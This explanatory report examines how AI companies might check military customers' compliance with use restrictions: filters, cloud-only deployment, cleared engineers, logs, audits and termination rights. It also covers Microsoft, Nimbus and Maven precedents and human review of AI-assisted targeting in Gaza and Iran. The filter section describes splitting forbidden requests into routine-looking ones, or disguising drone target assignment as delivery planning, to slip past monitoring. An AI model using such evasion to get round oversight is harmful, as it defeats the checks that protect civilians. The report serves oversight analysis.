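A working filter should catch blatant requests, such as one for software that lets a drone fire without approval. It will do worse when the violation depends on facts outside the text. If an analyst asks which of two million phones were at a certain address at the same time, the model may receive only device numbers and coordinates. That data doesn't show whether the owners are Americans or whether the analyst meant to watch them. An analyst can also split a forbidden task into a dozen requests that each look routine.

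False alarms are another difficulty. According to Warren (2026), the Pentagon said in May that its staff had written "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Thirty million would be about 200,000 a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one prompt in a thousand would then raise 200 false alarms a day, and someone with the right clearance would have to read each one. Traffic on classified networks may be much lighter, but a larger share of it will legitimately concern weapons and surveillance, so the rate of false alarms is likely to be higher there. OpenAI could make the filter less sensitive, but it would then miss more violations.

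### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI claims that its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment." That is true of a drone that must choose a target after losing its radio link. But under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous if its operator doesn't have to act after switching it on, wherever the computer is located.

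Suppose 40 armed drones are circling over a battlefield with working links to a data center. They send back pictures, and a model there identifies 25 vehicles as hostile, assigns drones to attack them, and sends out the coordinates. The drones carry only simple software for flying and for homing in on a vehicle. If nobody approves the assignments, the drones and the data center together select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Together they meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, even though the model runs only in the data center.

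The delay in reaching a data center wouldn't prevent a cloud model from assigning targets to a drone. If the model takes five seconds to answer, a truck traveling at 36 kilometers an hour will have moved 50 meters, and the drone's own tracking software could make up that distance. A cloud model would be too slow to aim a gun at an incoming missile, but assigning targets doesn't require that speed.

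Jamming is a better argument for OpenAI's view, because a military that expects jamming may not want weapons that need a constant link. But launchers at a fixed base can connect by cable, which is hard to jam, and some enemies have little jamming equipment.

OpenAI relies on filters as well as the cloud, and in this example every assignment would pass through the servers where those filters run. The filters might still miss an assignment, because the request could be a list of 40 positions and 25 other positions with an instruction to keep flying time short, which looks much like a delivery company's daily planning. An officer's approval, if there is one, comes after the model has answered and inside a different program, so the traffic through the filters would be the same with or without it. To tell the two cases apart, OpenAI would need approval records from the software that controls the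 drones, and its public description of the agreement mentions no such records.

Cloud-only deployment therefore excludes weapons that must carry the model on board, and it gives OpenAI a chance to notice some of the others. OpenAI publicly claims more than this. Even if OpenAI's filters caught the drones, the contract might allow them, because its weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human control.

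### Engineers with security clearance

People can notice things that software misses. OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government use the system, and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop."

In September 2026, The Intercept described contract records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments. OpenAI's February 27 amendment allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations.

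An OpenAI engineer who connects a model to targeting software would know whether the software has an approval step, and might see officers rushing through it. This may be the best information OpenAI can get. But engineers see only the programs the government chooses to show them, and their job is to make the model useful to the officers who might break the terms. An engineer who suspected a breach could not simply describe it to a manager who lacks clearance.

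"In the loop" also implies less control here than it does for weapons, because nothing OpenAI has published gives its staff the power to approve or stop a particular use.

According to the records, the companies and the Pentagon also exchange information regularly. Under all four agreements, the companies may receive briefings on "DoD operational missions and threats" to guide their development work. In return, they brief the Pentagon on new models, join simulated exercises and provide "risk forecasting," or predictions of the dangers future models may pose.

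A company can learn from these briefings how the Pentagon hopes to use AI, but it would also need a record of how the Pentagon has used it. Anthropic's agreement had the same provision, and Amodei still could not say how the military had used Claude. Khlaaf, the safety expert, objects to the risk briefings because companies that report on the dangers of their own products have a conflict of interest. She would prefer independent assessments.

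The same OpenAI amendment has a section called "System Oversight," which the government blacked out completely. It might give OpenAI a right to inspect logs, or it might only describe how the Pentagon supervises its own users. Because of the redaction, outsiders can't tell whether anything in the contract supports OpenAI's promise to verify compliance. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but they don't include those companies' classified-network agreements.

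### Logs and audits

A log can record who sent each prompt, when they sent it, and the model's output. After a disputed strike, it could show that the model ranked a building first at 2:02 p.m. and that an officer opened the ranking a minute later. It would not show whether the officer looked at the evidence, unless the targeting software recorded that as well.

Logs are useful only if someone keeps them. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes National Archives guidance that agencies should retain AI use as a record if they rely on it to make decisions or conduct official business. But each agency decides whether a use is a record or a personal convenience. An agency could treat an analyst's quick question to a chatbot as a convenience even if the answer influenced a recommendation to strike.

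In an audit, someone other than the user compares the logs with the rules. No published contract term gives an AI company the right to audit military use. The tests that the Pentagon runs before it deploys a new Claude model can't replace an audit, because Anthropic neither performs nor supervises them and they measure how the model behaves rather than what troops do with it.

The Pentagon has serious reasons to keep companies away from its logs. Anyone who read the prompts from a military headquarters could learn what commanders are worried about and where they may strike next. Each additional copy or reader gives foreign spies another way to obtain that information. Aircraft manufacturers do not get to review the missions their aircraft fly. The government also has its own inspectors and military lawyers, and Congress has committees that can see classified material. All of them answer to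 the public more directly than an AI company does.

But those overseers mainly check whether the military obeys the law and its own policies. If a contract forbids something that both allow, an inspector may have no reason to look for it, and the company, which cares most about the term, has the least access.

The Pentagon has planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials. OpenAI expects it to be an important forum for discussing privacy and new capabilities. Companies could raise general concerns there, but OpenAI does not describe the group as having any power to examine particular uses.

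### When the model is inside another company's product

Checking gets harder when the model reaches the military through an integrator, as Claude did through Palantir. An officer using Maven Smart System may click a button marked "rank targets" and never write a prompt. The integrator's software then composes the request from its own data and sends it to the model. Each means of checking changes accordingly:

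| Means of checking | Developer supplies the model directly | Model is inside an integrator's product |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Developer may run the service and can see how much traffic it gets | Integrator or a cloud provider may run it |
| Filters | Read what the user wrote | Read what the integrator's software wrote, which may omit the user's purpose |
| Cleared engineers | Developer's staff may see officers using the model | Integrator's staff see this, and the developer may have nobody there |
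| Logs | Cover prompts and answers | May also cover clicks and approvals, but the integrator or the Pentagon holds them |
| Audits | Developer needs a right in its contract with the Pentagon | Developer needs a right against the integrator, which needs permission from the Pentagon |

The integrator often knows more about how the model is used than the developer would under either arrangement, because it can see what happens after the model answers. Palantir, for example, could know how long officers spend on each approval in Maven, but it has little commercial reason to share that with a developer that might object.

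An integrator can bring a model to a customer that the developer's rules exclude. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* cites several OpenAI employees who said that the Pentagon had used OpenAI's models despite the company's 2023 ban on military use. At the time, the Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which had a license to OpenAI's technology.

A developer can always ask whether the military is keeping to the terms, but Anthropic's experience suggests that asking can be held against it. Michael's memo listed one executive's question to a software vendor among the reasons to consider Anthropic a risk. Judge Lin rejected that reasoning, writing that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions." But her ruling left the other designation in place, so a cautious supplier may still prefer not to ask.

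### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A model that refuses a forbidden request enforces a term without anyone having to watch. For that reason, one of the released records, a version of OpenAI's contract labeled "P00003," attracted particular attention. According to Biddle, it lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates."

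OpenAI says it never agreed to this. Its spokesperson said the document was a Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI." That denial is narrower than OpenAI's, since it would be true even if an earlier contract had contained the phrase.

The explanation is open to question. The Intercept asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received were labeled "draft". A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the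 lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no firm date. No corrected version appears to have been made public since.

Both parties now deny that the contract contains the phrase, and the government's lawyer has taken the same position in a court case where a false statement could have serious consequences. So OpenAI's account of the final text is probably right, but the signed P00003 would settle the matter, and neither side has produced it. The classified-network amendment of February 27 has a section about Mission Models with the same heading, and the government redacted everything under that heading.

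Even from the disputed wording, it is unclear what the Pentagon wanted. Ordinary models refuse many requests that are routine for a military, such as questions about enemy explosives, and a customer could reasonably want fewer such refusals. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards." OpenAI said in February that it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off." A model that rarely refuses could still run behind filters that report violations, but then OpenAI would depend even more on someone reading the reports.

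### What is the right to terminate worth?

OpenAI names one remedy if the government breaches the contract: "we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." The company can only do this if it learns of the breach. Most breaches of a use prohibition would be lawful acts inside a secret operation, so the people who know about them may not think there is anything to report.

The company needs evidence before ending a contract, because if OpenAI acted on a mistaken suspicion, OpenAI would be the party in breach. The proof would usually be classified, and the government can ask a court to keep state secrets out of a lawsuit. News reports may raise a suspicion without settling it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in its strikes on Iran. That would give Anthropic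 reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show what the model suggested or how carefully anyone checked it.

Ending the military's use of a model is also difficult. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude hours before Central Command's strikes, but the order gave the Pentagon six months to replace it. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* estimates that a replacement takes three months or more. Operators have to change the data they feed into the models, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies, and test whether the new models do what the military expects.

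A company that withdrew during a war could therefore leave troops without a tool they were using, and the government would resist. When Trump ordered the phase-out, he warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition, even though the government itself had ended the relationship. Under NSPM-11, the June memorandum, agencies must now make sure that no company can disable an AI system US forces depend on.

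Anthropic could not shut down a deployed copy of Claude, so ending its contract would not by itself have stopped the software from running. OpenAI may be able to stop serving its models from the cloud, which would make its right to terminate more useful. The memorandum aims to remove this kind of control.

Now that the Pentagon has eight suppliers, one supplier's withdrawal would do less harm to troops, but threatening to withdraw would also give that supplier less leverage.

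A company may gain more by withholding its next model. Each new version of Claude has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon wants the newest models within weeks of their release. Before handing over a new model, the company could ask how troops had used the old one. Withholding the new model wouldn't interrupt an operation, and it would be harder to describe as disabling a system that forces depend on. The company would still need to know what to ask, and the Pentagon could again turn to a competitor.

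### What Congress has asked for

Members of Congress have asked the Pentagon for some of this information. On July 6, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of the agreements with all eight companies, including changes either side proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic, whether it uses AI at any stage of target selection, and how it checks the accuracy of the results. She wanted answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. No reply appears to be public.

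Other requests followed reports of mistakes. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter from Democratic lawmakers who feared that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations. In October, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House for a closed briefing by November 11. Their letter was mainly about President Trump's own use of chatbots, but according to Wilkinson they also asked about contracts with AI vendors and the systems that detect non-compliance.

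Secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse information to Congress than to a company, because committees can read classified contracts in closed session. But neither an individual senator nor the senior minority members of a House committee can force the Pentagon to answer. They need a committee majority to issue a subpoena, or a law that requires disclosure.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes one such proposed law, which would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Because a contractor can report only what it can see, the developer in an arrangement like Claude Gov's could describe the model and its known weaknesses, but the Pentagon or the integrator would have to report how troops used it.

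## Have technology companies enforced their terms against military customers before?

Microsoft enforced its terms in September 2025, when it disabled some of the cloud and AI services it sold to Israel's defense ministry. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to do the same when they signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is a weaker precedent, because Google let a contract run out and did not enforce any term.

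### Microsoft and the stored phone calls

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

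Microsoft's standard terms of service include a prohibition, not specially negotiated for a military customer, on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. As Microsoft describes it, the rule prohibits the use itself, so it would apply even if Israeli law allowed the surveillance. Microsoft's terms and its AI code of conduct also require customers to keep human oversight of AI.

In May 2025, after press reports about the Israeli military's growing use of Azure, Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms of service or AI code of conduct (Microsoft, 2025). It warned that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. On August 15 it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second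 review, because the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations."

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 what the review had examined. The investigators read Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, to protect customer privacy. They found evidence about how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and about its use of AI services.

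A cloud company measures how much data each customer stores, and where, so that it can bill them. Those records can show that one customer is storing an enormous amount of data in one country, but not whose voice is on a recording. The Guardian's sources supplied the missing information. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

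Microsoft has not explained why its first review missed this evidence, which was in its own records. The most likely reason is that the first investigators were asking a broad question about harm in Gaza, while the Guardian told the second group which data to look for and where. Some employees may also have known more than headquarters. +972 Magazine describes Microsoft engineers in daily contact with Unit 8200, and quotes an intelligence source who said that "you don't have to be a genius" to guess what the audio files were. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that several employees managing projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. Microsoft says it had not known that anyone was using its services to surveil civilians.

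### What Microsoft cut off

Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli Ministry of Defense's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It did not name the unit that lost access, but Lawfare and others identify it as Unit 8200.

Smith wrote only that the evidence "supports elements of" the Guardian's reporting, not that Microsoft had proved a breach. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. In effect, Microsoft suspended the services on strong suspicion and left the customer to rebut it. Suspending a few services is less drastic than terminating a contract, the remedy OpenAI names, and easier to reverse if the suspicion is wrong.

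Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry. It still supplies software, professional services, Azure, and AI services including translation, and still helps protect Israel's networks from attack. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report, notes that the Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of them. An Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage" to the military's capabilities, though an official might say this even if it were untrue.

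In June, The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that the final summary left the findings unchanged and announced five follow-up steps. Microsoft will review national security deals more closely before signing them and reexamine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. It has also opened an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns. Headquarters could learn of a suspicion sooner as a result, but none of the steps gives Microsoft a new way to see what a customer is doing.

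### The Nimbus contract

Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Amazon would probably find it much harder to cut them off, because of the contract it and Google signed in 2021. Nimbus is worth $1.2 billion and runs for an initial seven years. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished +972 Magazine investigation, describes leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents that include a finalized version of the contract. The reported terms include these:

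- Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use violates their terms of service or their policies change. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.
- Israel may use any service it likes, provided that it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.
- If a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, the company must tip Israel off with a coded payment. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States, whose dialing code is +1.

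The second term is effectively an any-lawful-use clause, and it predates the one Hegseth ordered for the Pentagon by more than four years. The third could help Israel resist a foreign investigation, one of the few ways outsiders might learn how it uses the cloud. Israeli officials noted that the third term "might collide" with US law.

Google and Amazon both deny breaking the law. Amazon says it has no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations when a court order binds it, and that it has no "visibility into" its customers' workloads. In Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, Google calls the accusations false and says that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract." Google's point about tender documents is fair, but it doesn't address the claim that the reporters had seen the finalized contract. Google declined to say which demands it had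 accepted. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law is baseless, but it confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests."

Google has said repeatedly that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli overview of the contract, according to which only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. The Finance Ministry says the adjusted terms are confidential.

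Google's statement could be accurate but mean little. According to an internal report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), Israel did agree to the acceptable use policy. But the report treats that policy as a rule against things like computer viruses and sexual imagery, and says the government's requirements would prevail in any conflict with Google's terms.

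Google expected much of this before it signed. In the internal documents, Google predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the cloud, and later warned that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years. Google planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive information they could not share with the company. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google estimated that an Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

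A government that moves its agencies' records to a company's cloud depends on that company every day. Israel made its demands because its officials understandably feared that a foreign court, employees or shareholders could force a provider to cut off service. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum addresses the same fear.

Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus. Engadget, citing the Guardian, reports that it lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms. Keeping its freedom to suspend service therefore contributed to Microsoft's loss of the larger contract. When Microsoft did suspend service, the customer reportedly planned to move its data to one of the winning bidders.

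### Google and Project Maven

In June 2018, after thousands of employees petitioned against Project Maven, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew its contract for the project. Google kept working on it until the contract expired in 2019. The company never accused the Pentagon of breaking a term, and it published its principles against AI weapons only after announcing the decision.

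After Google left, other contractors, most prominently Palantir, took over the work that led to Maven Smart System. Much of the program moved to the Pentagon's mapping and satellite-imagery agency in 2023. Google's departure kept its own staff out of that work but did not stop the program. Google has since agreed to supply AI for classified military use.

### Why Microsoft acted and others did not

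| | Microsoft, 2025 | Nimbus | Maven, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became public | A specific use that the terms forbade | Mostly the contract's terms and Google's doubts about them | Google's part in the project |
| Could the company stop? | Yes, by suspending services | Reportedly not without penalties | Yes, by waiting for the contract to end |
| Did staff protest? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who could replace it? | Amazon, reportedly | Other cloud companies, though moving would be slow | Palantir and others |
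| What the company did | Disabled some services | Kept supplying them | Did not renew |

Staff protested in all three cases, so protest alone can't explain the difference between them. Protest seems to have mattered most at Google in 2018, when managers could give in without breaking a contract. At Microsoft, more than a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, and 60 investors, who held $80 million of shares in a company worth trillions, demanded a review of how it monitors misuse. Microsoft did not cut off any services until the Guardian published its evidence.

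That evidence was unusually useful because it described a forbidden use that Microsoft could check against its own records. Most reporting on Nimbus has instead revealed what the contract allows. Even if a journalist proved that Israel was storing intercepted calls on Amazon's servers, Amazon could say that its contract does not let it intervene.

The right to suspend is the clearest difference between Microsoft and the Nimbus companies, but it may not be the whole explanation, since Google and Amazon might have kept supplying Israel even with full power to stop. Google has defended Nimbus for years, and its parent company's board recommended that shareholders vote against an independent audit of how customers use its products in conflict zones. In April 2026, EFF wrote that it had seen no meaningful action from Google or Amazon since it raised concerns in late 2024.

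Withdrawal is easier to defend when the customer can switch to another supplier, because its operations can continue, but it is also less effective. If Israel moved the recordings to another cloud as planned, Microsoft enforced its terms without ending the surveillance. That may satisfy a company that only wants to avoid taking part, but it would not satisfy someone who wants a safety condition to protect the people under surveillance.

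Three cases support only modest conclusions. They show that a company can enforce a use prohibition against a defense ministry without reading the ministry's files, and that a customer can apparently negotiate in advance to remove that power. They don't show how often companies enforce their terms, because quiet enforcement rarely becomes public. For example, Microsoft says it denied some of Israel's requests for emergency help after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, which outsiders would probably not know if the company hadn't defended its record.

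Two of the cases also involve the same customer, and Maven is not a case of enforcement. Microsoft's customer was a foreign government's ministry, which had few ways to retaliate beyond taking its business elsewhere. Refusing the Pentagon is far riskier for an American company, as Anthropic discovered five months later.

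## What does human approval of a target amount to in practice?

Human approval usually means accepting or rejecting a recommendation that analysts and software have already prepared. This can be a real decision if the officer knows the evidence and has time to question it. An officer who sees a marked building on a screen, with hundreds more waiting, may add little beyond a signature but would still count as a human in the loop.

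### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose a US intelligence database lists a building in a port town as a naval barracks, and the military is planning to bomb the port. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software that would process the building as a potential target. It draws on official demonstrations, unpublished documents from Palantir and the interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

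Detection comes first. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, search drone and satellite footage and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target. Analysts used to do this by eye. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that they typically spent sixteen-hour days watching video (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). The barracks doesn't need to be detected, because someone entered it in the database years ago.

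Next, somebody has to identify the object. Maven puts video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Analysts then confirm or reject the AI's labels, which were often wrong in early testing. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time in those tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those figures are old, and no current ones appear to be public. A model that recognizes buildings also can't identify who sleeps in them, so for the barracks that information comes from the database entry.

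Large language models can also look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. A separate algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or missiles that could carry out the strike. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

The legal and civilian-harm reviews come next. A lawyer asks whether the building is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Civilian-harm specialists look at who lives and works nearby. Staff have begun to use software at this stage too. Stanley says that AI agents on GenAI.mil give them real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports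 that Claude is said to have drafted legal justifications inside Maven. A lawyer who is given a drafted justification starts from the conclusion that the strike is lawful and has to work backward to find any flaws.

A commander, or an officer acting for one, then approves the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack, all in one program. Stanley said in March that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand. After the strike, the user watches the result on a drone feed.

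In the demonstrations, most of the information the officer sees is about how to hit the building. It is not public whether the officer also sees the date of the latest photograph or any doubts an analyst raised.

The Pentagon has a good argument that this software gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer in March that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If software does the collecting, a targeting team can work much faster without thinking any less. CSIS similarly writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," but its evidence is about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with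 about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS does not report how many of the corps's targets were wrong.

### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known account of humans approving targets with minimal review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

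The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's directives.

The testimony is anonymous, and no outsider has been able to compare it with records of the reviews, but it comes from six people with direct experience. The denial also contradicts less of it than it first seems to. A program that combines intelligence sources and gives each person a score could be called a database or a prediction system, and officers in a hurry could ignore a rule that requires independent checks. The real disagreement is about what officers did before they approved a name, and logs of their work could largely settle it.

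The 10 percent figure also depends on who counts as a militant, and the sources said that the army broadened and narrowed that definition during the war.

A longer review would not necessarily have caught more errors. If Lavender marked 1,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of them, an officer who checked only that each one was a man would find the few women among those 100 errors and miss the rest, whether the check took 20 seconds or ten minutes. To find the others, the officer would need to see why the system had marked each person and have some independent evidence to compare that with.

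### How much time a reviewer has

Time still sets an upper limit on how much anyone can check. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed them, so the following numbers are only an illustration:

| Reviewers on duty at all times | Time for each of 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
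|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes |
| 5 | 7.2 minutes |
| 20 | 28.8 minutes |

Keeping five reviewers on duty around the clock takes ten people working 12-hour shifts. One person could approve all 1,000 targets in under six hours at 20 seconds each, the pace reported from Gaza.

The table may make the Iran reviews look more hurried than they were. Commanders planned the opening strikes before the war began, so they could have approved many of the targets then. Reviewers can also consider ten buildings on one base together. The first day was also exceptional. Stanley's total for the campaign was more than 13,000 targets in a matter of weeks. If that took six weeks, the average was about 310 a day, which would give five reviewers 23 minutes per target.

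However, the table's figures apply only if reviewers do nothing else. The 20 people in the 18th Airborne's targeting cell also had to find targets and match them with weapons, so they would have had less than 28.8 minutes for review at that pace.

### The 2026 Iran campaign

Central Command had used AI to find targets before, on a smaller scale. After strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, its chief technology officer said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, this was the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes.

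Officials have been much more open about the Iran campaign, at least about its speed. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds." In the same statement, Stanley said they had cut the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. The two figures must measure different things, but Stanley did not define either. The systems may only have spared people tedious work if "seconds" refers to finding a possible target, but nobody has time for a review if it covers the whole period from the recommendation to the order to strike.

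The published totals count the targets that US forces struck. They don't include how many targets Maven proposed, how many of those proposals people rejected, or how many targets turned out to be mistakes, so they don't show what human approval amounts to in practice. A high rejection rate would be good evidence that reviewers were exercising judgment.

Reports also differ on what Claude did. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Olson, Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Part of the difference may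 come from the word "target," since a journalist could use it for a place that software has flagged but an officer considers only a candidate.

Another model besides Claude was involved. In June, Stanley's office was drawn into a lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI. Just Security reports that Stanley, in a sworn declaration, credited a government version of the company's Grok model with contributing to Maven workflows that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. The word "contributing" leaves open whether Grok helped choose the targets or had another role, such as summarizing documents for the people who did.

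Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that there is a human in the loop during strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. All the public evidence suggests that he is right, but Congress can't tell from this how long that person spends reviewing a target or what they can see.

### The school in Minab

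On the morning of February 28, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though it has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

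The school stood on land that had belonged to the base, and US databases still listed it as a military facility, although evidence of the change was not hard to find. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, says that builders had apparently walled the school off from the base by 2017 and that a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings.

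Several people had a chance to catch the error before the strike:

- In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates.
- Reviewers looked at the building several times afterward without updating its entry.
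- When target information is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against recent satellite imagery, as Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, explains. It appears that nobody did this adequately.
- Senior officers received messages warning that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted," according to a CNN report described in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*.
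- Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Erfan writes that Central Command's team of them had shrunk from ten people to one.

The site was nonetheless an approved target, according to one person familiar with the strike, who told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Another recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list."

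### What is known about AI's part in the strike

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so AI's role has not been officially established. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. No findings appear to have become public since.

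Early reporting on the Iran school strike suggested that AI was not to blame. The New York Times wrote in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were at fault. Former military officials blamed outdated information that people had entered, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor explains that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared old and new satellite photos.

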